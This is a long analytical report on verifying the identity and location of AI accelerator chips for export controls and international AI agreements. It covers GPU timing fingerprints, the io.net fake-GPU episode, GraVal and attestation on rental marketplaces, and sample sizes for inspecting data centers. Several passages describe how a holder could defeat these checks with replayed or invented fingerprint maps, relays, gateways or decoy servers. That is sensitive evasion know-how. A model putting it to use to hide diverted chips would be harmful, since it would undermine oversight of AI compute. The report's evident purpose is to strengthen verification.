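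The verifier also can't set a tight deadline, because a genuine chip's run time varies. In *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues timed the same matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in working data centers, from the V100 to the H200. Times differed by 1.64 to 14.04 percent between GPUs, depending on the test, and by 0.98 to 6.46 percent when one GPU repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times. Changes in clock speed caused much of this variation, and temperature limits caused three-quarters of those changes. The counter race does much less arithmetic and may heat the chip less, so its time may be steadier. But a chip 17,400 kilometers away could still meet a deadline that allowed for 6 percent variation.

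A shorter race would make a distant chip harder to hide. If the chip saved 1 percent of the 150 milliseconds that Laor and colleagues needed, that would hide only 150 kilometers of distance. The verifier could also split the race into 100 short exchanges and send each new seed only after the previous answer arrived. A distant chip would then need 100 round trips, so the 29 milliseconds saved would hide only 29 kilometers. But each exchange would add start-up time and network delay, which vary, and nobody has published a test of this method. An inspector in the room could more simply unplug the network cable and ignore the time.

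### Maps of the delay between SMs and memory

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured fingerprints by timing memory reads instead of a race. They wanted to help cloud customers check that they get the GPU they pay for, without special permissions or Nvidia's keys. Their program lets one SM at a time read from a chosen region of memory. Each read depends on the result of the previous one, so the chip cannot overlap them, and the time per read shows how far apart the SM and the region are on the chip's internal network. The result is a map with a row for each SM and a column for each region.

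The maps hardly changed over six hours. The pair ran an RTX 5090, a gaming card from Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, at full load and took a map about once a minute, 358 in all. The delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 clock ticks, or 0.025 percent of the average. Each map's correlation with the first was at least 0.9997, where 1 would be a perfect match. The card ran at about 62°C and drew 384 watts throughout, so the run showed that the map is stable under constant conditions but did not test whether it changes with temperature.

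To see how each chip model's memory is laid out, researchers filled most of a chip's memory with data, timed reads from 64 places spread across it, and looked for groups of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that reached the same places quickly.

| Chip | SMs | How the SMs divide | Extra delay to the far half |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No division | – |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 ticks |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 ticks |

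These patterns follow from how Nvidia built the chips. The V100, from 2017, has a single shared cache in front of its memory. The H200's cache has two halves, so each SM reaches one half of the memory sooner than the other. The B200 consists of two dies, each with 74 working SMs. A read that stays on one die takes 278 ticks, and a read that crosses to the other takes 308, which is 15.5 billionths of a second longer.

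Such a map is good evidence of a chip's class if the inspector runs the program and can trust the output. It would distinguish a B200 from an H200 without anyone opening the package. It is weaker evidence against the most likely substitutes. The H100 has the same die as the H200, so the two would probably divide in the same way. Earlier measurements cited in a companion paper showed two halves in the A100 too. An inspector could still identify an A100 because it has only 108 SMs, and an H20 because it has even fewer, but counting SMs doesn't require a map.

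### Two products and two L40s

Alpay and Alpay also claim that the map identifies an individual chip, and report that a classifier separated two Blackwell GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with 100 percent accuracy. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs, so an inspector could tell them apart by counting. Alpay and Alpay removed the average and the spread from each SM's delays before classifying them, so the classifier relied on the shape of the pattern, but that shape can differ between two products simply because their layouts differ. They concede that the experiment does not show that two chips of the same model can be told apart, and cite older work for that.

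The companion paper, also from June 2026, supplies some of the missing evidence. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured two physical L40s, data-center GPUs with 142 SMs each. The average delay was almost the same on both, at 277.5 and 277.8 ticks, but the delays of individual SMs differed by as much as 37.7 ticks. The two chips' maps of delay by SM had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time, even after Alpay and Başaran removed the difference in averages. A separate classifier, trained to identify the first L40's SMs from their delays, was at least 98.6 percent accurate on that chip but got none right on the other.

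Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two chips are too few to show that every L40 has its own map. They suggest that the differences come from manufacturing variation and from which two of the die's 144 SMs Nvidia switched off. The second cause would make a poor fingerprint on its own, because there are only 10,296 ways to choose two SMs from 144. Among 100,000 L40s, about ten would share each choice on average. H200s have 12 of their 144 SMs switched off, which allows far more combinations. Measuring how much the choice contributes would require comparing several L40s that have the same two SMs switched off.

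### A recorded or invented map

Alpay and Alpay's scheme doesn't stop a host from submitting a map that it recorded earlier or made up. The customer's program packs its results into a "certificate" that contains separate hashes of the program's source code, its settings, the averaged measurements and the raw data. Anyone can recompute the hashes without a GPU, and they won't match if somebody has changed a number afterward.

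The hashes therefore show that nobody altered the file after making the certificate, but not that the numbers in it came from running the program on a chip. A dishonest host can make up numbers, hash them, and produce a valid certificate. The verifier sends no random challenge, and no key in the chip signs the result. The host also controls the computer between the customer and the GPU, so it could recognize the program and return stored numbers instead of running it.

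Because the maps are stable, a smuggler could measure an H200's map before shipping it, leave an ordinary computer in its place and submit the old map at each check, adding random variations of about 0.1 ticks so that no two copies looked identical. Asking for a random selection of memory regions would not prevent this, because the computer could store the whole map. Alpay and Başaran measured 142 SMs against 256 locations on their L40, which is 36,352 numbers, less data than a typical photograph.

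Inventing a map for a chip the host never had is harder only if the verifier has enrolled the real chip's map. Otherwise, the verifier can check only the class pattern, and a host can fake a B200 by writing down 148 rows and adding 30 ticks to the right half of the entries. Alpay and Başaran found that a formula with two numbers per SM and two per location reproduces 98 percent of the variation in a real map, so even the finer structure is simple to describe.

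A proxy computer can get past the fingerprint check by forwarding the request to the real chip, which measures its own map correctly and sends it back, or by using a recording. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint defeats relays because a proxy cannot reproduce the enrolled chip's map, but the proxy doesn't need to. Their location check has a related gap. They used 169 measuring stations around the world to time replies from the server that held the B200, discarded one impossible reading and placed the server within 44 kilometers of its stated data center. The replies came from an open network port on the server, so the check located only the server, and the GPU could have been elsewhere.

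The seeded race is stronger here because a holder who has never seen the seed has no recording to submit. The map is useful mainly to an inspector who attaches the GPU to a trusted computer. It has an advantage there because its noise is so small that one measurement may be enough.

### Restarts, heat and age

A fingerprint taken at enrollment has to match years later, in another country and another server. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles and temperature among the conditions they still have to test. Older work gives reason to worry about at least power cycles. A classifier that Laor and colleagues trained on ten PCs identified them up to 93 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 50.3 percent after the PCs were restarted. Some PCs kept the same fingerprint after every restart, while the fingerprints of others changed a great deal each time. A chip loses power on its way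 from the factory to a customer, so power cycles should be tested first.

Software updates can also lower accuracy. A Chrome update cut Laor and colleagues' accuracy from about 90 to about 60 percent, and training on both versions restored it. A governed chip runs under Nvidia's driver, which the owner updates, so the verifier would have to enroll each chip again after a major update or require the old driver during the test. Hohentanner and colleagues found steadier accuracy under various conditions, over more than 2 million fingerprints.

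Heat and load change the fine details of a timing map more than its overall shape. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour, and the average delay of each SM stayed within 0.08 ticks. But a classifier trained to identify SMs on the idle chip was only 8.5 percent accurate under load. Training it under load restored its accuracy to 91.4 percent. Laor and colleagues saw no effect from temperature, but they tested only between 26.4 and 37°C, and a busy data-center GPU is much hotter. The inspector should therefore measure the chip in the same state as at enrollment, probably idle and after a fixed warm-up. Tee and Happel suggest recording fingerprints over a range of conditions, which multiplies the work of enrollment.

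Nobody has published how a GPU's timing fingerprint ages. The nearest evidence comes from another kind of fingerprint, the pattern of zeros and ones that appears in some memory cells when the power comes on. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) found usable fingerprints in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) followed 16 small Arduino circuit boards for two years with about 175 million measurements. The number of bits that differed from the first reading rose by 19.3 percent. This drift is modest, but the boards did little except switch on and off, and an accelerator that runs hot for five years may change more. The verifier could follow the drift by updating a chip's record after every successful check, but if an impostor passed once, its fingerprint would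 replace the genuine chip's.

### Enrolling a million chips

To check a chip once a week for five years, the verifier needs to enroll 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the H200 experiment, enrollment takes 2,080 runs of 2.9 seconds, or about 100 minutes per chip. Manufacturers could include this in the runs they already do on new chips to find early failures, but enrolling a million chips would still take about 1.7 million chip-hours. Chips that Nvidia has already sold have no enrollment record. An inspector can enroll them now, but later checks would only show whether the chip is the same one that was there that day.

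Accuracy also tends to fall as the number of devices grows. Laor and colleagues collected 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' computers over seven months. With only ten earlier collections per device to compare against, their classifier named the right device 9.2 percent of the time, and with only one, 5.4 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for random guessing. Identification should be much more accurate for a governed chip under an inspector's control, because the volunteers' computers were running other programs and a browser measures time crudely. Tee and Happel still expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the population grows.

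A decoy check tests whether a chip is the particular one its holder claims to have, rather than picking it out of a million, so the danger is a lookalike. If, for illustration, 1 in every 10,000 pairs of H200s were similar enough to pass for each other, a smuggler with 1,000 H200s would have about a 10 percent chance of finding a stand-in for any given missing chip. The 24 chips in the experiment make only 276 pairs, so the experiment would probably have missed a resemblance that rare.

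### Learning to predict the answers

A holder who could predict a chip's answer to any seed would not need the chip. Engineers have studied this problem for two decades in physically unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits designed to give answers that depend on accidents of manufacturing. The simplest common type, the arbiter PUF, is also a race. Two signals run through a chain of stages, and each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths at that stage. Whichever signal arrives first determines the answer, +1 or −1. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write it as

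answer = sign of (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N).

Here w is the time difference each stage adds. Manufacturing fixes these differences, and nobody knows them. Each x is +1 if the number of swaps from that stage to the end is even and −1 if it is odd, so anyone who sees the challenge can work it out. Suppose a chain has three stages with time differences of 3, −5 and 4 picoseconds, and the challenge swaps the paths only at the second. Then the x values are −1, −1 and +1, the sum is −3 + 5 + 4 = 6, and the answer is +1.

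An attacker who watches enough challenges and answers can estimate the time differences, because each answer rules out some of the possible values. Standard machine-learning methods do this with a modest number of examples. Designers responded with more complicated circuits, and attackers kept breaking them. Fei and colleagues mention the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 that lasted until 2024. *Going Deep* (2020) reports about 99 percent accuracy from deep learning on two complex designs for which an older method did no better than guessing.

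Some designs have resisted machine-learning attacks so far. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) describes one where a model guessed each bit correctly 51.5 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Fei and colleagues warn against trusting such results, because a new design may look secure only until somebody builds an attack suited to it.

The seeded race on a GPU is similar in structure to an arbiter PUF. The attacker can work out the waiting times from the seed and the published code, but doesn't know how long each SM's request takes to reach the counter. Each round reveals the order in which more than 100 SMs arrived, whereas an arbiter PUF reveals a single bit. However, requests that arrive together interfere with each other, which a simple sum of delays would not capture. Tee and Happel developed the race by trial and error, without a detailed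 understanding of the chip, so they can't say how hard it is to model, and they did not attempt an attack.

The holder could collect plenty of data to build a model that predicts the chip's answers. A chip that runs the race without a break for 30 days produces about 890,000 answers, each to a seed the holder chooses. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that designers report both the accuracy an attacker can reach and how many questions and answers it takes to reach it. The designer of a governed GPU should show that this number is far above 890,000. The model doesn't have to be perfect, because a genuine chip's own answers vary from run to run and the pass mark has to allow for that.

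A successful model would do the same damage as a copied key, because a cheap computer at the approved site could use it to answer well within 2.9 seconds. The model would also be easier to obtain than the key, since a smuggler would only have to run software on each chip and could automate that for thousands of chips before shipping them.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret. The manufacturer would have to run the secret programs on each chip at enrollment, since the verifier needs answers to compare against. When the verifier first uses a new program, a decoy that can imitate the real chip only on the old ones has to forward the program to the real chip. Whether the verifier notices depends on how tight a deadline it can set.

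## Fake GPUs on rental marketplaces

Since at least 2024, people have tried to make money by defeating GPU checks on online marketplaces that rent out strangers' computers. Anyone can connect a machine, and the marketplace pays its owner in money or crypto tokens, sometimes even when no customer is using it. Better GPUs earn more, so some people pretend to own them. They need a check to pass without the chip, as does a smuggler who wants to hide that a chip is gone.

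### The io.net incident

io.net, a marketplace built on the Solana blockchain, raised $30 million in March 2024 at a valuation of a billion dollars, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. That month it also started rewarding people who connected GPUs, and many of them hoped for an airdrop, a free handout of the company's planned token. Connections grew exponentially. At first the new devices looked normal and sent valid "heartbeats", regular messages that show a device is online, as CryptoRank reported. By early April the company knew that some were fake and was using fast, heavy workloads to catch them, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*.

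Ahmad Shadid, io.net's founder and chief executive at the time, published his account of an attack on the company's network on April 28. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports his estimate that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect some ten days earlier. He called this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

Cheats used at least two methods. Chainspot quotes Shadid as saying that some people sold "virtualized GPUs" and other faking services to anyone who wanted to collect rewards. Protos reported that others used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent devices appear in io.net's public list. The second method requires no GPU, real or simulated. A government register of chips would have the same weakness if outsiders could write to it.

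### How a computer misstates its GPU

The simplest way to find out what GPU a computer has is to query its driver, the software that controls the GPU. But the owner can alter the driver or run a virtual machine, a simulated computer that reports whatever hardware the owner chooses.

lasy's *Fake GPU Operator* documents a legitimate tool of this kind, which lets programmers test cluster software without buying GPUs. It replaces nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command for listing the GPUs in a machine, with an imitation that prints the usual table and names an H100. Customers of ordinary cloud companies also have to rely on a reported model name, which is why Alpay and Alpay time memory reads instead.

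Running any real computation exposes a virtual machine that reports a GPU but has none. If the machine has a cheaper GPU than the one it reports, that GPU can do some of the work, so the marketplace has to measure how much.

### Seven counts of one network

Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, had been publicly questioning io.net's numbers. On April 27 he posted four different counts of its GPUs. A later article, *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?* (rargulati and Shkreli, 2024), put the number actually available at 320. The table lists these counts beside the figures in Shadid's account.

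| Source | What the figure covers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Shkreli | Total for which he saw no support | 564,306 |
| Shadid | "Verified" after a first set of tests | 120,000 |
| Shkreli | Unexplained figure that did not change | 69,415 |
| Shadid | Real, active and able to work in a cluster | about 12,000 |
| Shkreli | Counted by hand in io.net's public list | 11,107 |
| Shkreli | Offered when he tried to rent | 7,648 |
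| rargulati and Shkreli | Actually available | 320 |

Shadid conceded that cheats had inflated the 120,000 figure too, so the first tests let many fakes through. The number of fakes is harder to determine, because the 12,000 figure also excludes genuine GPUs that were idle or unable to work in a cluster. Shkreli's hand count is the closest thing to an outside check on the 12,000 figure and agrees with it fairly well. But he counted entries in io.net's own list, and one of the company's executives suggested that he had ulterior motives.

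### The hourly puzzle

io.net responded by making every device do some work. Coinlive reported that the company had introduced a "proof-of-work" process for all devices, would publish the logs and had postponed its token. Its dashboard began to show connected devices and verified ones separately.

According to the company's *What is Proof-of-Work?*, each device must solve a puzzle every hour like the hash search described earlier, which usually takes up to 15 minutes. Devices that pass get a blue mark, and those that fail get a red label and may lose their rewards.

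The process also checks that the device has as much memory as its owner reported, because cards that hash at similar speeds can have very different amounts. For example, Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 gaming card at about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, against 67 trillion for the H100. A 4090 might pass as an H100 in a hash search, but it has only 24 GB of memory. In 2024 io.net planned to add the memory check to the puzzle and to make suppliers deposit tokens that they would lose if they cheated.

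Even with the memory check, the process doesn't test the tensor cores. One real GPU might also solve the puzzles for several listed devices. If each puzzle takes 15 minutes and io.net doesn't send them all at once, a single GPU could solve four an hour.

Genuine devices sometimes fail the check. A device busy with another job may not have enough free memory, and machines with more than three GPUs often fail if they run Windows. A correctly configured device can also run out of time because the search depends on luck, in which case io.net tells the owner to repeat the setup.

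The number of verified GPUs later rose again. Nansen, a blockchain analytics company, reported 60,000 in March 2024 and 327,000 in March 2025, when about 5,350 of them were ready to work in clusters. The 2024 figure is five times Shadid's count from the following month, so it either measured something broader or included fakes. A genuine GPU may not be ready for a cluster, so the low number of cluster-ready GPUs in 2025 isn't evidence of fraud. It does show that customers can't infer much about what they can rent from the number of verified GPUs.

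Reviewers learn more about a marketplace by renting from it. In *GPU.net*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried another marketplace, which advertised 121,000 GPUs. Every attempt to book the standard H100 or H200 produced an error. They did get one plug-in H100 and a machine with two L40S cards, each in about two minutes, but one of the two machines had no GPU drivers. They were testing availability and did not report finding fakes.

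### GraVal

Chutes runs AI programs for customers on machines owned by anonymous suppliers, whom it calls miners. It belongs to Bittensor, a blockchain network whose "subnets" each pay tokens for a particular service. Chutes developed its own GPU validator, GraVal.

Chutes's 2025 instructions to suppliers describe GraVal, a test that runs matrix multiplications that start from information about the device. At least 95 percent of the GPU's memory must be available for the test, which is 76 GB on an 80 GB H100, far more than a gaming card has. GraVal runs when a supplier adds a GPU and again each time a customer's program starts. The runs at program start also calculate a decryption key. Chutes says that only the advertised GPU can decrypt the traffic sent to the program. If so, a supplier can't pass the test with an H100 and then serve customers from a cheaper card.

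A later version has the GPU do a chain of matrix multiplications and times them. To avoid sending gigabytes of results, the GPU returns only diagonal slices of the matrices. The diagonal of a single product would prove very little, because each number on it depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. A cheat could calculate the diagonal of a 32,768-row product with about 2 billion operations instead of 70 trillion. If each multiplication uses the entire previous product, a cheat can take this shortcut only on the last one, which saves a tenth of the work in a chain of ten.

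The later version of GraVal derives its key from a random challenge and the GPU's UUID, an identification number that the driver reports. Chutes says this ties the connection to the physical hardware. But any program on the machine can read the UUID, and another GPU with enough speed and memory could probably use it to do the same calculation, unless the code also measures something physical about the chip. GraVal is therefore better evidence of what a GPU can do than of which GPU it is.

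Outsiders can't easily check Chutes's claims about GraVal, because the later version's code is closed and nobody appears to have published an independent test of it. In a post about its other security software, Chutes argues that no security claim is credible without access to the source code. By that standard, its claims about GraVal deserve little weight.

### From puzzles to signed reports

According to Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, Chutes later moved its whole platform to hardware attestation. The validator sends a random number, the server's Intel processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and the Nvidia GPU supplies its own report. The server receives the key to its encrypted disk only if both are valid. Agar says the validator no longer needs any GPUs, which saves a lot of money.

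The change also narrowed the range of hardware Chutes accepted. Chutes had encouraged suppliers to run everything from the T4 to the H100, but older and consumer cards can't do this kind of attestation. Afterward it supported only Hopper chips and a recent workstation card, and it later added the B200 and B300.

Chutes says that attestation proves the hardware is genuine and that not even its owner can see a customer's data. The TEE.fail attack on Intel processors contradicts this. Chutes' suppliers are strangers who keep their own machines at home or in a data center, so they have the physical access the attack requires.

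Agar describes a simpler trick for machines without GPUs, which Chutes was still working to support. A supplier puts a gateway in front of a genuine machine, lets that machine pass attestation, and then redirects the customer's login to another computer. The remedy is to include the machine's login key in the signed statement and have the customer's software check it. An inspector who tests a chip over a network has the same problem.

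### Paying for rentals and checking samples

Two other Bittensor networks publish less about how they catch fakes, but their rules show how payment affects cheating. Lium accepts only GPUs on a fixed list, from the old GTX 1060 to the B300. Its validators connect to each machine, examine its hardware and time a synthetic workload. Lium pays nothing for an idle T4 or RTX 4080, so nobody has a reason to fake one, but someone who owns one has a reason to present it as an H100. Rental income is separate from these payments, and a customer who rents a supposed H100 may notice that it is slow.

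ByteLeap's *System Overview* gives rental income 70 percent of the weight in a supplier's score and matrix benchmarks the other 30 percent. In the benchmark, the machine first sends a Merkle root, a single hash calculated from all parts of its answer. The validator asks to see randomly chosen parts only after receiving this hash, so the machine can't calculate just those parts. If a cheat skips a tenth of the work, a check of 20 random parts would miss it about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the cheat skips half, the chance of missing it is about one in a million.

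ByteLeap tests only machines that nobody is renting and relies on customers to check the ones they rent. Someone offering a fake GPU could therefore avoid the test by renting it themselves, although the marketplace's fee would make this costly.

### What carries over to governed chips

A governed chip's owner can forge a device report as easily as a marketplace supplier can, and has more to gain. A single computing test isn't enough either, so a remote check should tie the test to what the chip does next, as Chutes tried to do with its decryption key.

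The marketplaces' location problem is much easier because a customer who rents an H100 usually doesn't care which one it is or where it is. If a supplier relays the work to a real H100 in another country, the customer still gets the computing they paid for. The marketplaces' validators therefore have little reason to set the tight deadlines that would expose a relay, and passing their checks is no evidence that a chip has stayed where its exporter sent it.

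Mistakes also do less harm on a marketplace than in chip governance. A marketplace can refuse to pay a doubtful supplier, who can try again an hour later, and it can absorb some fraud as a business expense. If genuine chips failed 1 percent of hourly checks, a data center with 10,000 governed chips would produce 2,400 false alarms a day, each of which could look like a diverted chip. Checks that took 15 minutes an hour would also use a quarter of the data center's computing time, which no owner would accept.

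People who fake GPUs on rental marketplaces mostly seem to do it in software, so a test that has worked against them may still fail against a government laboratory that can open chips.

Marketplaces can also change their tests overnight and keep the code secret, as Chutes does. A government that wrote a test into an international agreement would have to show it to the other side first, and that side's engineers could then practice defeating it.

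## Inspecting a declared data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of several plans for letting rival states check each other's AI computing. Each state would declare its data centers and chips, and inspectors would check the declarations. The report, written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, suggests that negotiators could publish part of the test for decoy chips and keep the rest secret. Outsiders could then vet the published methods, while the secret ones would still deter cheating.

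These plans usually treat declared and undeclared chips as separate problems. Inspectors monitor how a state uses the chips it has declared, while intelligence services look for sites it has kept secret. A decoy puts the real chip in both groups, because the inspectors' list shows it in a rack while the state secretly runs it elsewhere. The state could move the chip to a locked room down the corridor, beyond the reach of the monitoring equipment, whereas a smuggler evading export controls has to get it into another country.

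*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans and sorts their measures into 34 categories. Seven plans include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. No category is specifically for testing whether a declared chip is genuine. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if authorities track every new chip into a monitored facility, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That is true only if nobody can later swap a tracked chip for a decoy.

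As a last resort, if inspectors can't tell what a facility's chips are doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator cut the power, which they consider reliable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also provides for switching chips off and verifying that they stay off. But switching chips off leaves a similar gap, because a chip without power can't answer a challenge, so a dummy could pass for a real one. Inspectors would have to test the chips before the shutdown.

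### What inspectors would check

Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed inspecting random samples of AI chips to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a trace of the model it was training. An inspector would confirm that the serial number matched the chip requested, read the record, and look for signs of tampering with the chip's security. Shavit doubts that attestation can withstand a state with unlimited physical access, but expects most physical attacks to leave visible damage.

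A dummy would fail this inspection because it has no record to read, but a working decoy might pass because none of the steps measures what the chip can compute. Shavit also suggests taking chips to a neutral site, mainly for states that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centers. This would also stop a decoy from relaying queries to a genuine chip elsewhere, because the inspectors would control the network.

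Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, deal with decoys most directly. They wrote for American export officials but expect the methods to be useful for international agreements. Drawing on the Supermicro indictment, they advise inspectors to check the company's representatives against names submitted in advance, look for disturbed stickers, and test whether equipment works. They would use serial numbers only for screening and treat attestation from a powered-on chip as a stronger check. A rack of H20s connected to a relay would pass these checks unless the inspectors also timed its arithmetic or cut its network connection.

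Avellar and Grunewald also propose that officials pick chips at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The short deadline is supposed to show that the chips were already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so someone who could get a chip through customs quickly might still meet the deadline. Because the chip would arrive without the holder's network, embassy staff could test its speed and attestation with no possibility of a relay, if they had a machine to run it on.

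Baker and colleagues consider deception by a chip's designer as well as its owner. A state that makes its own chips could understate their speed, so they suggest comparing a new chip with known ones, or stripping a few down layer by layer and scanning them. They also warn that a chip's security module could itself be a decoy, present on the silicon but not connected to the parts it should control. They propose random checks and hard-to-forge identifiers to track chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

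The proposed interviews and whistleblower programs might be among the best defenses against large-scale staging. In one alleged case, a hired crew filled a warehouse with thousands of replicas, and any member could have reported it. These measures might help less against a small swap, since replacing 20 servers might take only two trusted technicians.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford consider it fairly straightforward in principle for a state to show inspectors what it has declared, but much harder to prove that it has nothing else. They also point out that the supply of chips is finite, so the more chips inspectors account for, the fewer can be hidden. Each undetected decoy makes this count wrong because inspectors record a chip as accounted for when it is not.

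Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to revealing where their chips are. They suggest monitoring such chips with attached hardware while hiding their exact location. This could protect military secrets, but inspectors could not verify a chip's presence or examine it in person.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is possible now but takes a lot of labor. The paper cites a framework whose highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits, attestation and destructive tests of sample chips. According to the framework, this level is not yet feasible.

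### How many servers to test

Inspectors can't test everything, so they need to know how large a sample must be. Suppose a share f of the servers at a site is fake, and inspectors test n servers at random with a test that never misses a fake. Each server they pick is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore about

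1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of the servers are fake and inspectors test n servers chosen at random, the chance that they miss every fake is about (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident of finding at least one, they need that chance to be 0.05 or less. If 20 percent of the servers are fake, they need to test 14, because 0.8¹³ is 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044.

The formula is approximate because inspectors don't test the same server twice. At a site with 2,000 servers, 20 of them fake, the exact chance of missing every fake is 1980/2000 × 1979/1999 × 1978/1998 and so on, with one factor for each server tested. The table gives both the approximate and exact values.

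| Share of fakes | Fake servers at a site of 2,000 | Sample from the formula | Exact sample for 2,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 299 | 277 |
| 5% | 100 | 59 | 58 |
| 20% | 400 | 14 | 14 |

For a given share of fakes, the size of the site hardly matters. If 5 percent of servers are fake, testing 59 chosen at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, even at a site of 200,000 servers. If only 1 percent are fake, four visits that each test 59 randomly chosen servers give a 91 percent chance of finding one.

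If an agreement aims to detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors have to test a larger sample when the state owns more chips. The draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, the number in two servers. To have a 95 percent chance of finding two fake servers among 2,000, inspectors would have to test 1,553 of them. Shavit's figures also grow with the state's total, because a training run of a given size needs the same number of chips however many the state owns. Catching a run the size of Google's PaLM model would take about 3,000 inspections a year if the state had 100,000 chips, and about 300,000 if it had 10 million.

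A smuggler can also spread the fakes around. To remove 160 of the site's 16,000 GPUs, a smuggler might empty 20 servers or take one GPU from each of 160 servers. To find the second pattern, inspectors need to check only 36 servers if they test all eight GPUs in each, but almost 300 if they test one GPU per server.

No test catches every fake. If a test detects a fake with probability d, the share of fakes f in the sample-size formula becomes f × d. A test that catches half of the fakes therefore raises the sample needed to detect a 5 percent share from 59 to 119. If d is zero, as it was when Supermicro's auditors counted cases in a warehouse, no sample is large enough to find the fakes.

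Testing 58 servers means testing 464 GPUs. If 1 percent of genuine chips fail the test, about five will need a second test before anyone moves them.

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site. At that rate, one inspector would need almost half a year to check 464 GPUs and more than two years to check the 277-server sample. Inspectors could work much faster by running a timed test on many machines at once.

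### Who picks the sample

The arithmetic assumes that the 58 servers are picked at random. If the holder of a 2,000-server site picks them, it needs only 58 real servers, and the other 1,942 could be empty cases. The American rule on H200 exports also has the laboratory choose the chips.

Random sampling can fail if the holder learns early which servers were chosen. If 20 of 2,000 servers are fake, a sample of 277 contains about three fakes on average. With a few hours' notice, staff could replace those three with real servers from racks the inspectors had not picked. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample once they are in the building, and nobody should move equipment until they finish.

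A state may suspect that foreign inspectors will pick the servers they most want to spy on. The two sides can avoid this by choosing the numbers together, with a method that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use for a network device:

1. Each side secretly picks a random number and adds a long random string to it.
2. Each side sends the other a hash of the result, which commits it to the number without revealing it.
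3. Both sides reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's hash.
4. They add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 2,000.

If the inspectors picked 1,437 and the state picked 902, the sum is 2,339. Subtracting 2,000 gives 339, so they test server 339. Neither side can steer the result as long as it fixes its own choice before seeing the other's. The long string hashed with each number stops the other side from finding that number by hashing all 2,000 possibilities.

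### Challenging every chip at once

As with SAGE's checksum, one real chip can answer for several decoys if inspectors challenge them one at a time. A typical H100 solves the matrix problem described earlier in 86 milliseconds, and the deadline is 150 milliseconds. If inspectors challenge all the chips at once, a hidden H100 needs 172 milliseconds to answer for two decoys, so it misses the deadline for the second.

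Each chip must also get its own challenge. If they all got the same one, a single real chip could solve it and send the answer to the others. Inspectors would need an expected answer for each of 16,000 GPUs, which one large server processor could compute in about eight days at the 43 seconds per answer estimated earlier.

Even if the inspectors challenge all 58 sampled servers at the same moment, real chips in the other 1,942 servers can answer for any decoys in the sample. The inspectors can prevent this in two ways. They can challenge every GPU at the site at once, which briefly interrupts all of the owner's work. Or they can unplug the sampled servers from the network and connect each one to a small computer of their own. The second option stops only the 58 servers, and it also prevents them from relaying challenges to chips in another country. The inspectors should still test those servers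 at the same time, so that nobody can move parts from a server that has passed to one that is waiting.

Challenging the whole site doesn't help if the real chips are in a hidden room, only microseconds away by cable. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors check a facility's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no concealed rooms. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a hash of all data that passes through the wires connecting a data center to the outside, and auditors could later ask to see the original data. Their design might expose a relay to another site but would not capture traffic that stayed inside the building, and they leave the search for secret transmitters to others.

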